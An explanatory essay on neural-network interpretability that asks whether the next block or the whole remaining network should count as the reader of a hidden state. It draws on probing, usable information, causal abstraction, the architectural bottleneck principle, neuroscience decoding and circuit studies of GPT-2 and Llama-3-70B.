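# Which later layers should count as the reader of a neural network's internal representations: the next block or the whole remaining network?

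## What does it mean for later layers to read a representation, and why does it matter which ones?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer gives the next a list of numbers called the hidden state, and anything about the input that affects the output has to pass through it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, therefore often ask what a given hidden state encodes.

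On one appealing view, a hidden state encodes whatever the network's own later layers can read from it. This ties a state's content to its use and could exclude codes that only an analyst with a clever decoder would find. The view has to specify which later layers count, because twenty layers working in sequence may easily extract something that the next layer alone cannot. Researchers seldom argue about this choice explicitly, so one has to infer their positions from work on probing, causal abstraction, feature learning and the philosophy of representation.

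### Hidden states, blocks and the residual stream

When a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes the words "The keys to the cabinet", it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. It then alternates between attention blocks and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens it has access to and brings in a weighted mixture of the information in their vectors. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. To continue the sentence with "are", the model has to move the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", and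 only attention can do that.

Both kinds of block add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. An early block can therefore add something to the stream that no other block uses until near the end. The last block is followed by the readout, also called the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's row. Whether the model continues with "are" or "is" depends on which token's dot product is larger.

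### Information that is present but not usable

Researchers usually find out what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a small model (most often linear) that predicts a chosen variable from hidden states, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this limit as well established among people who build probes.

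Why would information be present and yet useless? Cryptography gives the cleanest case. An encrypted message carries a great deal of information about the sender's plans in the sense of classical information theory, and none that an eavesdropper without the key can exploit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) started from that mismatch and proposed a measure that depends on who is decoding. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, write it as

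$$I_V(Z \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $Z$ is the hidden state, $Y$ the variable of interest and $V$ a family of permitted predictors. $H_V(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest average prediction error (measured as log loss) that any predictor in $V$ can achieve given $Z$, and $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $Z$. If $V$ contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If $V$ contains only linear functions, it gives the part of that information that a linear predictor can use. The amount of usable information in a state is undefined until $V$ is specified, and "the later layers" is one proposal for $V$.

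In real models, a representation can contain information that the model can't yet use. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed the Pythia language models through training. By step 512, very early in training, a linear probe on the final hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own readout still chose between the two verb forms at chance. They call such information available but not yet natively expressed. The gap is largest early in training and closes later on several tasks, but something similar occurs in fully trained models. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

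A weak probe result is also unreliable evidence of what later layers can read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens covering the objects for others changed the prediction even where probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from those tokens, but swapping them no longer changed the prediction. A probe can therefore miss information that later layers use or detect information that they don't, so finding out what they can read requires examining those layers directly.

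### Three readers

Call the part of the network whose ability to use a hidden state decides what that state encodes the *reader*. The notation of Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, makes the candidates easy to write down. Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and let $f_\ell$ be the function that computes the next one, so that $h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell)$. The last function, $f_L$, turns $h_L$ into the network's output. For a transformer, let each $f_\ell$ stand for one attention or MLP block together with the addition to the residual stream, and let $f_L$ be the readout. Then, with $\circ$ meaning that the function on the right runs first:

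- The next-block reader is $f_\ell$ alone.
- The bounded-depth reader is $f_{\ell+k-1} \circ \dots \circ f_\ell$, the next $k$ functions, with $k$ fixed in advance. Where fewer than $k$ remain, it stops at the output.
- The whole-remainder reader is $f_L \circ \dots \circ f_\ell$, everything from the hidden state to the output.

At the last layer, all three readers are the same function, $f_L$. The Pythia result above therefore doesn't favor any of them, because only the readout remained, and when it failed to use the plural, every reader failed. The readers differ at earlier layers, and they differ most at the first. A model with twelve attention blocks and twelve MLP blocks has 25 functions after its first hidden state, counting the readout. The next-block reader consists of only the first of these functions, while the whole-remainder reader consists of all 25.

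A block adds its own contribution, $b_\ell(h)$, to the residual stream, so $f_\ell(h) = h + b_\ell(h)$ and the old state mostly survives inside the new one. If "reading" meant only that the information can still be found in the result, the next block would read nearly everything. We therefore have to define what the next block reads as whatever affects $b_\ell(h)$.

The other detail is whether "the output" means the list of scores or only the winning token. In a small example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a hidden state equals a label $Z$, which is 0 or 1, and the two output scores are 0 and $Z - 2$. The second score is −2 when $Z = 0$ and −1 when $Z = 1$, so the scores determine $Z$. But both values are below 0, so the model always picks the first token. The whole remaining network therefore reads the label if the output is the list of scores,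 but not if it is the winning token.

### Testing a reader by intervention

The most direct way to find out whether later layers use a representation is to change it and run those layers on the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this for distinguishing information that enters the computation from information that is merely decodable. Causal abstraction formalizes the idea by comparing a network with a simpler algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

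*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, written $(a = b) = (c = d)$. An obvious algorithm computes whether $a = b$ (call this $P$), then whether $c = d$ (call this $Q$), and compares the two results.

For example, suppose the objects are numbers and the base input is (3, 3, 5, 2). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. In the source input, (1, 4, 6, 6), the second pair matches. An *interchange intervention* on $Q$ runs the algorithm on the base but gives $Q$ the value it has on the source. $P$ and $Q$ are then both true, so the answer changes to yes.

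The same operation works on a network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hand-build a network whose first hidden layer has four units: ReLU($a-b$), ReLU($b-a$), ReLU($c-d$) and ReLU($d-c$). A pair matches exactly when both of its units are zero. The hidden state is (0, 0, 3, 0) on the base input and (0, 3, 0, 0) on the source input. Copying the last two units from source to base gives (0, 0, 0, 0), the state the network produces when both pairs match. Any later layers that solve the task will therefore output yes, as the algorithm predicts.

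*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use three shapes instead of numbers, so there are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 triples for swaps that replace both variables from different sources. Their hand-built network agrees with the algorithm in every case.

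Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own unit. Suppose that one unit holds $P + Q$ and another holds $P - Q$, with true and false written as 1 and 0. Copying either unit from the source then transfers a mixture of the two variables. An *alignment map* solves this problem. It is an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses the hidden state in coordinates that match the algorithm's variables. Here, a 45-degree rotation of the axes with a reflection is enough. The analyst computes $\phi(h)$ for both inputs, swaps the coordinate for $Q$, applies the inverse of $\phi$ to recover a hidden state, and runs the later layers. In practice, distributed alignment search finds $\phi$ by gradient descent, making the network's final outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers found no set of individual neurons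 that corresponded to $P$ and $Q$, but they could separate the two variables by rotating the hidden layer.

This procedure leaves the network's weights unchanged and scores only the final answer, so the reader is the whole remaining network. IIA does not measure which later block responded to the swapped coordinate, or whether the next one did.

### Depth, weights and maps

Three choices are easy to confuse: how many layers the reader has, whether it uses the network's learned weights, and how freely the analyst may choose the alignment map.

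*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that a layer contains but no later layer reads. It adds one neuron to some layer of an ordinary English language model. The neuron records the grammatical gender of the subject, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original.

The reader's depth makes no difference for this neuron, because the network's learned weights pass nothing on from it to the next block or any later one. The reader's weights do matter. A *frozen reader*, which keeps the learned weights, gets nothing from the neuron, while a *retrained reader*, with the same architecture but weights fitted afresh to extract gender, could learn to use it at once. The choice of alignment map also matters. The model has a direction in its hidden states that controls whether the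 next verb is singular or plural, and a linear alignment map can combine the idle neuron and that direction into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose verb number by gender.

Frozen weights test what the later layers do read, while retrained weights test what layers of that kind could read. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) keep these questions separate in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, where they train a fresh attention head as a probe. A study by He and colleagues shows how much the choice of weights can matter when the reader is a single matrix in both cases. They took the final hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model about a thousand steps into training. The model's readout at that step scored "is" higher, while the readout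 from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scored "are" higher. Over their whole set of such prompts, the later readout raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. This gain was fragile, since accuracy dropped to 0.566 when they rotated the later readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

Freezing the reader also doesn't settle how much freedom the analyst has. Almudévar and Ortega analyse model stitching, in which researchers take the later part of one network, keep its weights fixed, and train a map that translates another network's hidden states into a form that this part accepts. They prove that if the fixed part makes the best possible use of its inputs and the map may be any function, stitching succeeds perfectly whenever the other network's states contain the needed information, however hard it is to extract, because the map can do the decoding. An analyst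 who reports using "the model's own later layers" has therefore specified the reader's weights but not how much decoding the map was allowed to do.

### Gerrymandered encodings and the dilemma

If we can choose any map to read a layer, we can make the layer seem to encode an arbitrary property of its inputs. The simplest example is a layer whose hidden state is a single number between 0 and 1, with eight possible inputs that each produce a different value. We number the inputs from left to right along this line, and the property is whether an input's number is odd. If we cut the line between each pair of neighbours and colour the segments alternately red and blue, every odd input falls on red and every even one on blue, so the layer "encodes" oddness.

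The same trick works for any yes-or-no question about the eight inputs. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways of answering such a question, and seven or fewer cuts can produce any of them. An analyst limited to one cut can produce only 16. A code that exists only because somebody drew boundaries like these is a *gerrymandered encoding*, named after electoral districts drawn to get a chosen result. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but somebody can draw such boundaries there too, as long as different inputs land on different points.

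Restricting alignment maps to linear functions would rule out complicated boundaries, but it would also rule out some complicated codes that networks really use. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two.

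Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe a *non-linear representation dilemma*. An analysis that allows only linear alignment maps can miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. But if the maps can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm can be found in every network. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing which maps to allow between these extremes.

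A criterion of readability is meant to take the rule for what counts as a code from the network instead of from the analyst's taste. On the coloured line, a pattern of red and blue would count as a code only if the reader responds differently to the two colours. How many of the 256 patterns qualify depends on how many changes of colour the reader can follow. A single small block can bend its response at only a few places along the line, but a long stack of blocks can bend it at a great many, so a criterion that counts the whole stack as the reader may exclude very little.

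## What is the case for letting the next component define what is readable?

The simplest way to keep a criterion of readability strict is to choose a small reader, such as the network's next component. That component can compute only some functions of a hidden state. If a code is too complicated for it to decode, the encoded information is unavailable at that step of the computation.

Pimentel and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for designing probes, the *architectural bottleneck principle*. To estimate how much information a component could extract from the hidden states it receives, a researcher should train a probe with exactly the same architecture as that component. Here, "could extract" means the most the component would get with the best possible weights, which is an upper limit on what it gets with its actual weights.

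Under this principle, a researcher can copy part of a block, a whole block or a stack of blocks. Pimentel and colleagues never claim that only the next component counts, but they do give reasons for letting the architecture set the limit and, in an appendix, a reason for preferring small components. The case for the next-block reader rests on those reasons and on a similar argument in neuroscience.

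### Older rules for choosing a probe

Before 2022, people who built probes followed one of three rules, which Pimentel and colleagues contrast with their own. According to the *linearity principle*, which they trace to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, probes should be linear because a network's earlier layers exist to make information linearly separable for the last one. This makes sense at the last layer, but earlier hidden states feed into non-linear blocks, so the network doesn't have to keep information in linear form there.

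The *maximum information principle* allows a probe to be as complex as necessary to extract all the information in a layer. But different sentences usually produce different hidden states, and when they do, a powerful enough probe can recover from any layer whatever it could recover from the sentence itself, so its results don't distinguish one layer from another. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that neuroscientists know this problem as "decoding from the retina". An unlimited decoder could identify the object a person is looking at from the signals in the eye, but that doesn't mean that the retina recognises objects.

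Researchers who follow Hewitt and Liang's *easy-extraction principle* look for the simplest probe that still performs well. Hewitt and Liang had shown that an expressive probe can memorise random labels, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the hidden states. These researchers measure simplicity by the probe's architecture or by the amount of data needed to train it, but neither measure necessarily reflects what the network itself can compute.

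The architectural bottleneck principle reproduces each of these rules under some condition. A probe that copies a transformer's final readout is a linear probe. If a component is expressive enough to capture the true relation between the hidden state and the variable, a probe that copies it extracts all the information the hidden state holds about the variable, as the maximum information principle requires. Because a component has limited capacity, a probe that copies it can extract only information that is fairly easy to extract.

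Whether information in a hidden state is readable can depend on which component reads it. Suppose a hidden state stores two features, $a$ and $b$, along separate directions, and each is either 1 or −1. No weighted sum with a threshold can determine whether $a = b$. Two ReLU units can, because $\text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(-a-b)$ is 2 when the features match and 0 when they don't. An MLP block could therefore read whether they match, but the final readout could not. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested probes on two such features in a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance, and a quadratic probe, which can multiply features together, scored 1.000.

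The link to maximum information is also a weakness, because copying the next component limits the reader only as much as that component is limited. An MLP block in a large model has thousands of hidden units, so a probe that copies one is a powerful classifier.

### Measuring what a component could extract

Pimentel and colleagues measure extractable information with V-information. Their family of permitted predictors, $V$, is the set of all functions that the component can compute under any setting of its weights. They also report the share of the total that this family can get at, which they call the V-coefficient:

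$$C_V = \frac{I_V(R \to A)}{I(R; A)}$$

Here $R$ stands for the hidden states, $A$ for the variable of interest, and $I(R; A)$ for ordinary mutual information.

V-information, or usable information, suits the comparison of layers because it can rise as well as fall. Ordinary mutual information obeys the data processing inequality, meaning that no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else. The mutual information about a sentence's grammar can therefore only stay the same or shrink from one layer to the next, which makes the middle layers look pointless. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information about its topic, but *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* shows that it creates usable information for a program that can classify only unencrypted text. Similarly, a network's layers can make grammar easier for the next component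 to use without adding information that the input lacked.

Later layers can also discard information, which complicates comparisons between layers. A later layer may lose some information about which word it is processing while gaining information about the word's role in the sentence. If a researcher trains one probe on the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and another on the later layer, the lost information can mask what the later layer gained. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes conditional probing, a remedy that Hewitt and others proposed in 2021. One probe receives the embeddings alone, another receives the embeddings joined to the later layer, and the difference in their prediction error measures what the later layer adds. By this measure, deeper layers contributed more than the separate comparisons had suggested.

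V-information measures what a retrained reader could extract from the hidden state, so it does not apply directly to a frozen reader. Its definition requires the family of predictors to include some that ignore the hidden state. A trainable probe can usually do this by setting some weights to zero, but a component with fixed weights is a single function and cannot be adjusted this way.

### The attentional probe

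Pimentel and colleagues tried out the principle by asking how much grammar an attention head could extract. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices. Only attention moves information between words, so a transformer that uses grammatical relations to decide how to combine words has to extract those relations in its heads.

The variable was the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, its parent. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, and the verb is the root of the tree. A head compares words $i$ and $j$ by multiplying their hidden states, $r_i$ and $r_j$, by a key matrix $K$ and a query matrix $Q$ and taking the dot product of the results. It then converts these scores into weights:

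$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

The weights for each word $i$ sum to 1, so $w_{ij}$ can serve as the probe's degree of belief that $j$ is the parent of $i$. An extra vector of zeros stands for the root. The probability of a whole tree $a$ is the product of the weights along its links, divided by the sum of the same product over every possible tree:

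$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}$$

Suppose the weights from "dogs" are 0.8 to "chase" and 0.1 each to "cats" and the root. The weights from "cats" are 0.7 to "chase", 0.2 to "dogs" and 0.1 to the root, and those from "chase" are 0.6 to the root and 0.2 to each noun. The product for the correct tree is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. Three words allow nine trees, whose products add up to 0.516, so the correct tree has a probability of about 0.65. That is a loss of 0.62 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for a blind guess among the nine, so the hidden states contributed 2.55 bits. A fifteen-word sentence, the average length in the English data, has about 29 quadrillion possible trees, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the sum of their products without listing them.

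Pimentel and colleagues started the probe with random values in $K$ and $Q$ and trained it to give high probability to the trees that linguists had annotated. They kept the language model that supplied the hidden states fixed, and made the probe the same size as the models' own heads. They tested multilingual BERT on Basque, English, Tamil and Turkish, and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on English only.

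An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits (90 percent) from BERT's seventh layer, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It also extracted most of the information in the other three languages, though the total for Turkish was only about 15 bits, probably because the Turkish sentences were the shortest. The same kind of probe could not recover most of the tree from an untrained model with BERT's architecture.

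The untrained model is evidence that the criterion excludes something. If every sentence still gets its own hidden state, an unlimited decoder would recover as much grammar from the untrained model as from the trained one. A single head recovers much less from the untrained model, so training must have put the grammar into a form that a head can use.

A second control shows that a probe can miss information if it is too simple. Some earlier syntax probes used one matrix where an attention head has two. With $K = Q$, the score for $i$ and $j$ equals the score for $j$ and $i$, so the scores alone can't separate parent from child. The best version of this symmetric probe recovered only 23 bits in English. A researcher who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that an attention head couldn't extract about five more bits.

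These figures suggest that the reader's depth makes little difference, at least for syntax. If the true total is close to 31.2 bits, a reader with many more layers could extract at most about three bits more from BERT's seventh layer than one retrained head. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that total using a more powerful parser. The probe copies only the part of a head that computes attention weights. A complete attention block has several heads, which also move content between words, so it might extract somewhat more.

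Pimentel and colleagues argue for small components because large probes are hard to train well. A probe's measured error can exceed the lowest possible error for three reasons: its architecture is too limited, its training fell short of the best weights, or the test set is too small to give a reliable measurement. Only the first is relevant to the researcher's question. A single head can be trained well enough that the limits of its architecture should account for most of the excess error. If the probe resembled the whole of BERT, its architecture would impose almost no limit, and most of the excess would come from imperfect training. Pimentel and colleagues warn that the measurement could then be vacuous. This warning counts against retraining the whole remaining network as the reader, but it doesn't apply if the network is frozen, because a frozen network needs no training.

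### What a head could read and what it does read

In the paper's last experiment, Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT's own attention heads without retraining them. They put the heads' attention weights into the tree formula in place of the probe's and counted how often the resulting trees gave a word its correct parent. None of the heads produced attention weights that strongly resembled a syntax tree, although a retrained head could extract 90 percent of the tree from the same model's hidden states.

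So the retrained reader and the frozen reader give very different results even when both have the same architecture and receive the same input. The retrained head shows only that such a component can learn to extract syntax, and Pimentel and colleagues leave open how much of that syntax BERT's own heads use. What the next block can read is therefore ambiguous until we specify whether the block keeps its original weights or is retrained.

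The result with frozen heads is weaker evidence than it may seem, though. Pimentel and colleagues point out that each head might handle only some grammatical relations, so that the tree is spread over several heads. A head could also depend on syntax without producing attention weights shaped like a tree, for example by attending only from each verb to its subject. Testing for this dependence would require changing the syntactic information in the hidden state and checking whether the head's attention weights change.

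A newer study gives another reason not to assume that a network uses whatever can be decoded from it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested language models on questions that had a tempting shortcut answer and a constraint that was either active or removed. In Qwen3-14B, a linear probe on layer 27 could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with 94.5 percent accuracy. But the strength of the signal along the probe's direction had a correlation of only 0.125 with the model's preference for the correct answer over the shortcut. In GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 88.0 percent and 0.224. These correlations don't show what changing the signal would do, but they suggest that the later layers made little use of information that a linear probe could easily extract.

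Researchers don't always distinguish between information a later component could extract and information one does extract. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) trained linear probes to predict numerical scores that appeared in a prompt. In late layers, the probes explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the scores at best, and the paper concludes that the scores are accessible to downstream computation. That is fair if "accessible" means that a later component with suitable weights could extract them, but the probe results don't show that any component does.

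### Related work since 2022

Few studies seem to have followed the architectural bottleneck principle directly, and no prominent one from 2025 or 2026 appears to adopt or test it by name. The "attention probes" that have become common are related to it mostly in name. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version in which an MLP first transforms each token's activations. A learned query vector then determines how much weight each token gets, and a learned value vector determines what it contributes to the final score. This query vector is the same for every input, whereas a transformer's own attention head computes its query from a token's hidden state. The accuracy of such a probe therefore doesn't show how much information a single head of the model could extract.

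Lee and Kondor come closer to the spirit of the principle, since they derive the permitted probes from a component of the network, the final readout. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models give identical scores on every input, their final hidden states can differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). A probe family should therefore stay the same under any such map, so that it describes the model rather than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If the family must also be finite-dimensional, which keeps the probe from becoming too powerful, it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

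This explains why linear probes are a reasonable choice, but it doesn't rule out other choices, because the family of quadratic probes also stays the same under these changes of coordinates. It also addresses a slightly different question from that of Pimentel and colleagues. The final readout can compute only linear functions of the hidden state, so a quadratic probe may give stable results about things the readout could never read.

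An attention head, however, can use some quadratic information, since its raw score multiplies features of one word by features of another. Lee and Kondor tested a relation of this kind, subject-verb agreement in number, on three small Pythia models. They trained linear probes on individual words, then combined the probes' scores. With a linear combination, the chance of ranking a matching pair above a mismatched one was between 0.73 and 0.76. Adding a single product of two weighted sums raised it to between 0.90 and 0.96. A linear probe would therefore miss much of a relation that the form of an attention head is well suited to compute. Lee and Kondor add that the symmetries of middle layers may be weaker or only approximate, which could justify richer probes there.

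### The neuroscience argument for simple readout

Neuroscientists, who had faced the same problem for years, often train a linear decoder on activity recorded from a brain area to predict what the animal or person is seeing. They treat success as a sign that the next area could use the information. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) explains that a linear decoder computes a weighted sum, which is roughly what a single neuron can do with its inputs. If the decoder succeeds, a downstream neuron connected to enough of the recorded cells could extract the same information in one step. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit".

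This argument carries over to transformers. Apart from a normalisation step, every attention head and MLP block begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. If a linear probe can find a feature, the first matrix of the next block could extract it with suitable weights. Linear decodability is therefore enough to show that the next block could read the feature, but it isn't necessary, because the block can also compute non-linear functions.

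Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky questioned linear probes a year before the architectural bottleneck principle appeared. They argued that the best test of whether later computations can use a feature is a decoder that mimics how those computations extract it. Most maps between the layers of a language model are non-linear, so a linear probe doesn't mimic them faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues then made mimicking the downstream extraction a general rule and built a probe that follows it.

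A linear decoder may miss information that the next brain area could extract in one step. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) grants that linear codes are easy for a neuron to read, but notes that individual neurons already compute non-linear functions of their inputs and that populations can handle much more complicated codes. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) finds no reason to assume in advance that the brain relies on linear decoders at all, particularly in higher areas that support flexible thought.

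A linear decoder can also be too permissive. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) points out that real readout probably draws on few neurons, while a linear decoder can combine every measurement in a region. With whole-brain recordings, it may combine signals that no single brain area receives. In the paper's most concrete example, linear decoders use scans of the primary visual cortex to work out the orientation of lines that a person is viewing. Part of that success may come from how orientation preferences vary across the map of the visual field, which gives whole voxels (the small volumes that a scanner measures) a slight bias. The decoder can use that bias even if no downstream neuron does.

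In some data, the choice between a linear and a non-linear decoder hardly matters. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) found that both kinds identified the type of trial about equally well from recordings of several brain regions, once they could use enough dimensions (ten or fewer were sufficient). This agreement makes a linear proxy safer for variables of that kind. But both decoders could be relying on information that is present in the recordings and that the brain ignores.

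Ivanova, Schrimpf and their co-authors suggest replacing the sharp line between linear and non-linear decoders with a range of increasing complexity, and treating a feature as more likely to be used downstream if a simpler decoder can extract it. This proxy makes sense for the brain, where nobody knows exactly how one area reads another. In an artificial network, researchers know every operation in the next component and can copy it. The strongest reason for the architectural bottleneck principle may be that it makes the proxy unnecessary.

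### Usable by whom?

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of these debates by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three levels at which researchers speak of representation. At the lowest level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At the next, the information must be useful for some goal or in a format that the system could use. At the highest, the state must affect what the system does. The review doesn't rank the levels by merit, since each supports a different kind of research.

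Pimentel and colleagues' retrained head belongs to the middle level, and interventions on a frozen network belong to the highest. The middle level has an advantage when a system is still learning. Baker and colleagues imagine a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound without knowing what it means. The memory has little effect on behaviour at first but becomes useful as the person learns the language. A criterion that requires actual use would exclude the memory until then, just as a frozen reader misses information that a network will use only later in training.

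What counts as usable also depends on the user. Baker and colleagues give the retina as an extreme example. An average person's brain contains a complicated decoder that gets from retinal signals to the identity of an object. If that whole decoder is the user, one could say that the retina represents objects in a usable format. The format isn't usable if the user is only the next stage of processing, because much of the decoding is still to be done.

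Researchers who study the brain can treat either the next area or the whole animal as the user of a representation, depending on the task they want to explain. The next area is the user when they study how it transforms the output of another area, but they can treat a whole mouse as the user of its internal map when they study how it finds its way to food. The next component is therefore the right reader for questions about a single step, but not necessarily for questions about behaviour.

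A definition of representation and the test for it can assume different readers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that the system itself be able to exploit the information in a state, and takes the system to be the entire language model. It then offers probes, typically small ones, as a simple test of this. If a small probe fails, that may only show that the information isn't available in one easy step, and the rest of the model might still extract it.

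It can also be unclear which component is "next". Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that brain areas don't form a simple chain. In the primate visual system, about a third of all possible pairs of areas are directly connected, so an area's output can reach several others without passing through a fixed next stage. Similarly, when blocks share a residual stream, the first component to receive a piece of information may not be the one that reads it.

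## What would a reader limited to the next block miss?

Information in a transformer's residual stream often goes unused for several blocks before a later block uses it, sometimes when processing a different word. A reader limited to the next block misses all such information, so how much this limit matters depends on how common these delays are.

### Which block is next?

In most current language models, each layer runs an attention block and then an MLP block. Only attention can move information between words, so the next block can carry "plural" from "keys" to "cabinet" only when the representation comes from just after an MLP block, where the next block is attention.

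Other architectures change the order in which blocks read and write. The Pythia models run the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel on the same input, so a hidden state can have two next blocks, neither of which receives the other's output. *Ladder-residual* (2025) describes a design in which block $i+1$ receives the residual stream as it was before block $i$ added its output. This lets several processors exchange the results of one block while they compute the next, which sped up text generation by up to 29 percent on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Block $i+2$ is then the first that can read block $i$'s output, so the next-block rule, taken literally, would imply that nothing a block has just written is readable.

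An attention head at a later word can read the hidden state of an earlier one, so "the next block" could mean the next block at the same word only, or at that word and every later one. Even under the broader meaning, the reader would miss a good deal.

### A signal that waits in GPT-2 small

The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 percent of such sentences. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, which they number by layer and then by head, both from zero.

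At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it. All four write information about the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second. At the final word, "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and copy that information to the final position. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 also act at "to". The copied information shifts their attention from "John" to "Mary", and they copy "Mary" to the output.

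Thirteen blocks separate head 0.1 from head 7.3 (the MLP of layer 0 and both blocks of layers 1 to 6), and seven separate head 3.0 from head 7.3. Even the shortest links in the circuit, such as the one from head 8.10 to head 9.6, cross one MLP. A strict next-block reader would therefore miss every link from one head to another.

The information held for later layers here is mainly about position. Wang and colleagues changed the output of the heads in layers 7 and 8 so that it gave the wrong position for the first "John" but still the right name. The correct name's average logit lead over the other name fell from 3.55 to −0.99. Altering the position information in the earlier heads' outputs caused a drop at least 88 percent as large as altering the heads in layers 7 and 8 directly. Changing the names while keeping the positions caused a drop less than 8 percent as large as the direct change.

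The researchers found the links using *path patching*. They ran the model on a second sentence with three unrelated names and took one head's output from that run. They then fed this output only to a chosen group of later heads, kept all other heads at their original values, and measured how much the correct name's lead shrank. Because the MLPs in between could still change in response, the method shows that no other head relayed the signal, but not that the signal crossed 13 blocks unchanged.

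### A pointer in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. They then asked the model what Carla believes her container holds.

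For many layers, the hidden state at the last token holds a pointer that amounts to "the second drink" rather than the word "coffee" itself. A later attention block uses this pointer to find "coffee" in the prompt and copy it to the last token.

Prakash and colleagues tested this with a second story that reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, making the first drink, tea, the right answer. They copied the last token's hidden state from the second story into the first, one layer at a time. If the state already contained the answer, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the first story, which is wrong for both stories. Copying at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

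The pointer is thus in place for about 18 layers, or 36 blocks, before the model follows it. The experiment scores only the final answer, so it doesn't rule out that blocks in between also read or rewrite the pointer. But it shows that the drink itself arrives long after the pointer.

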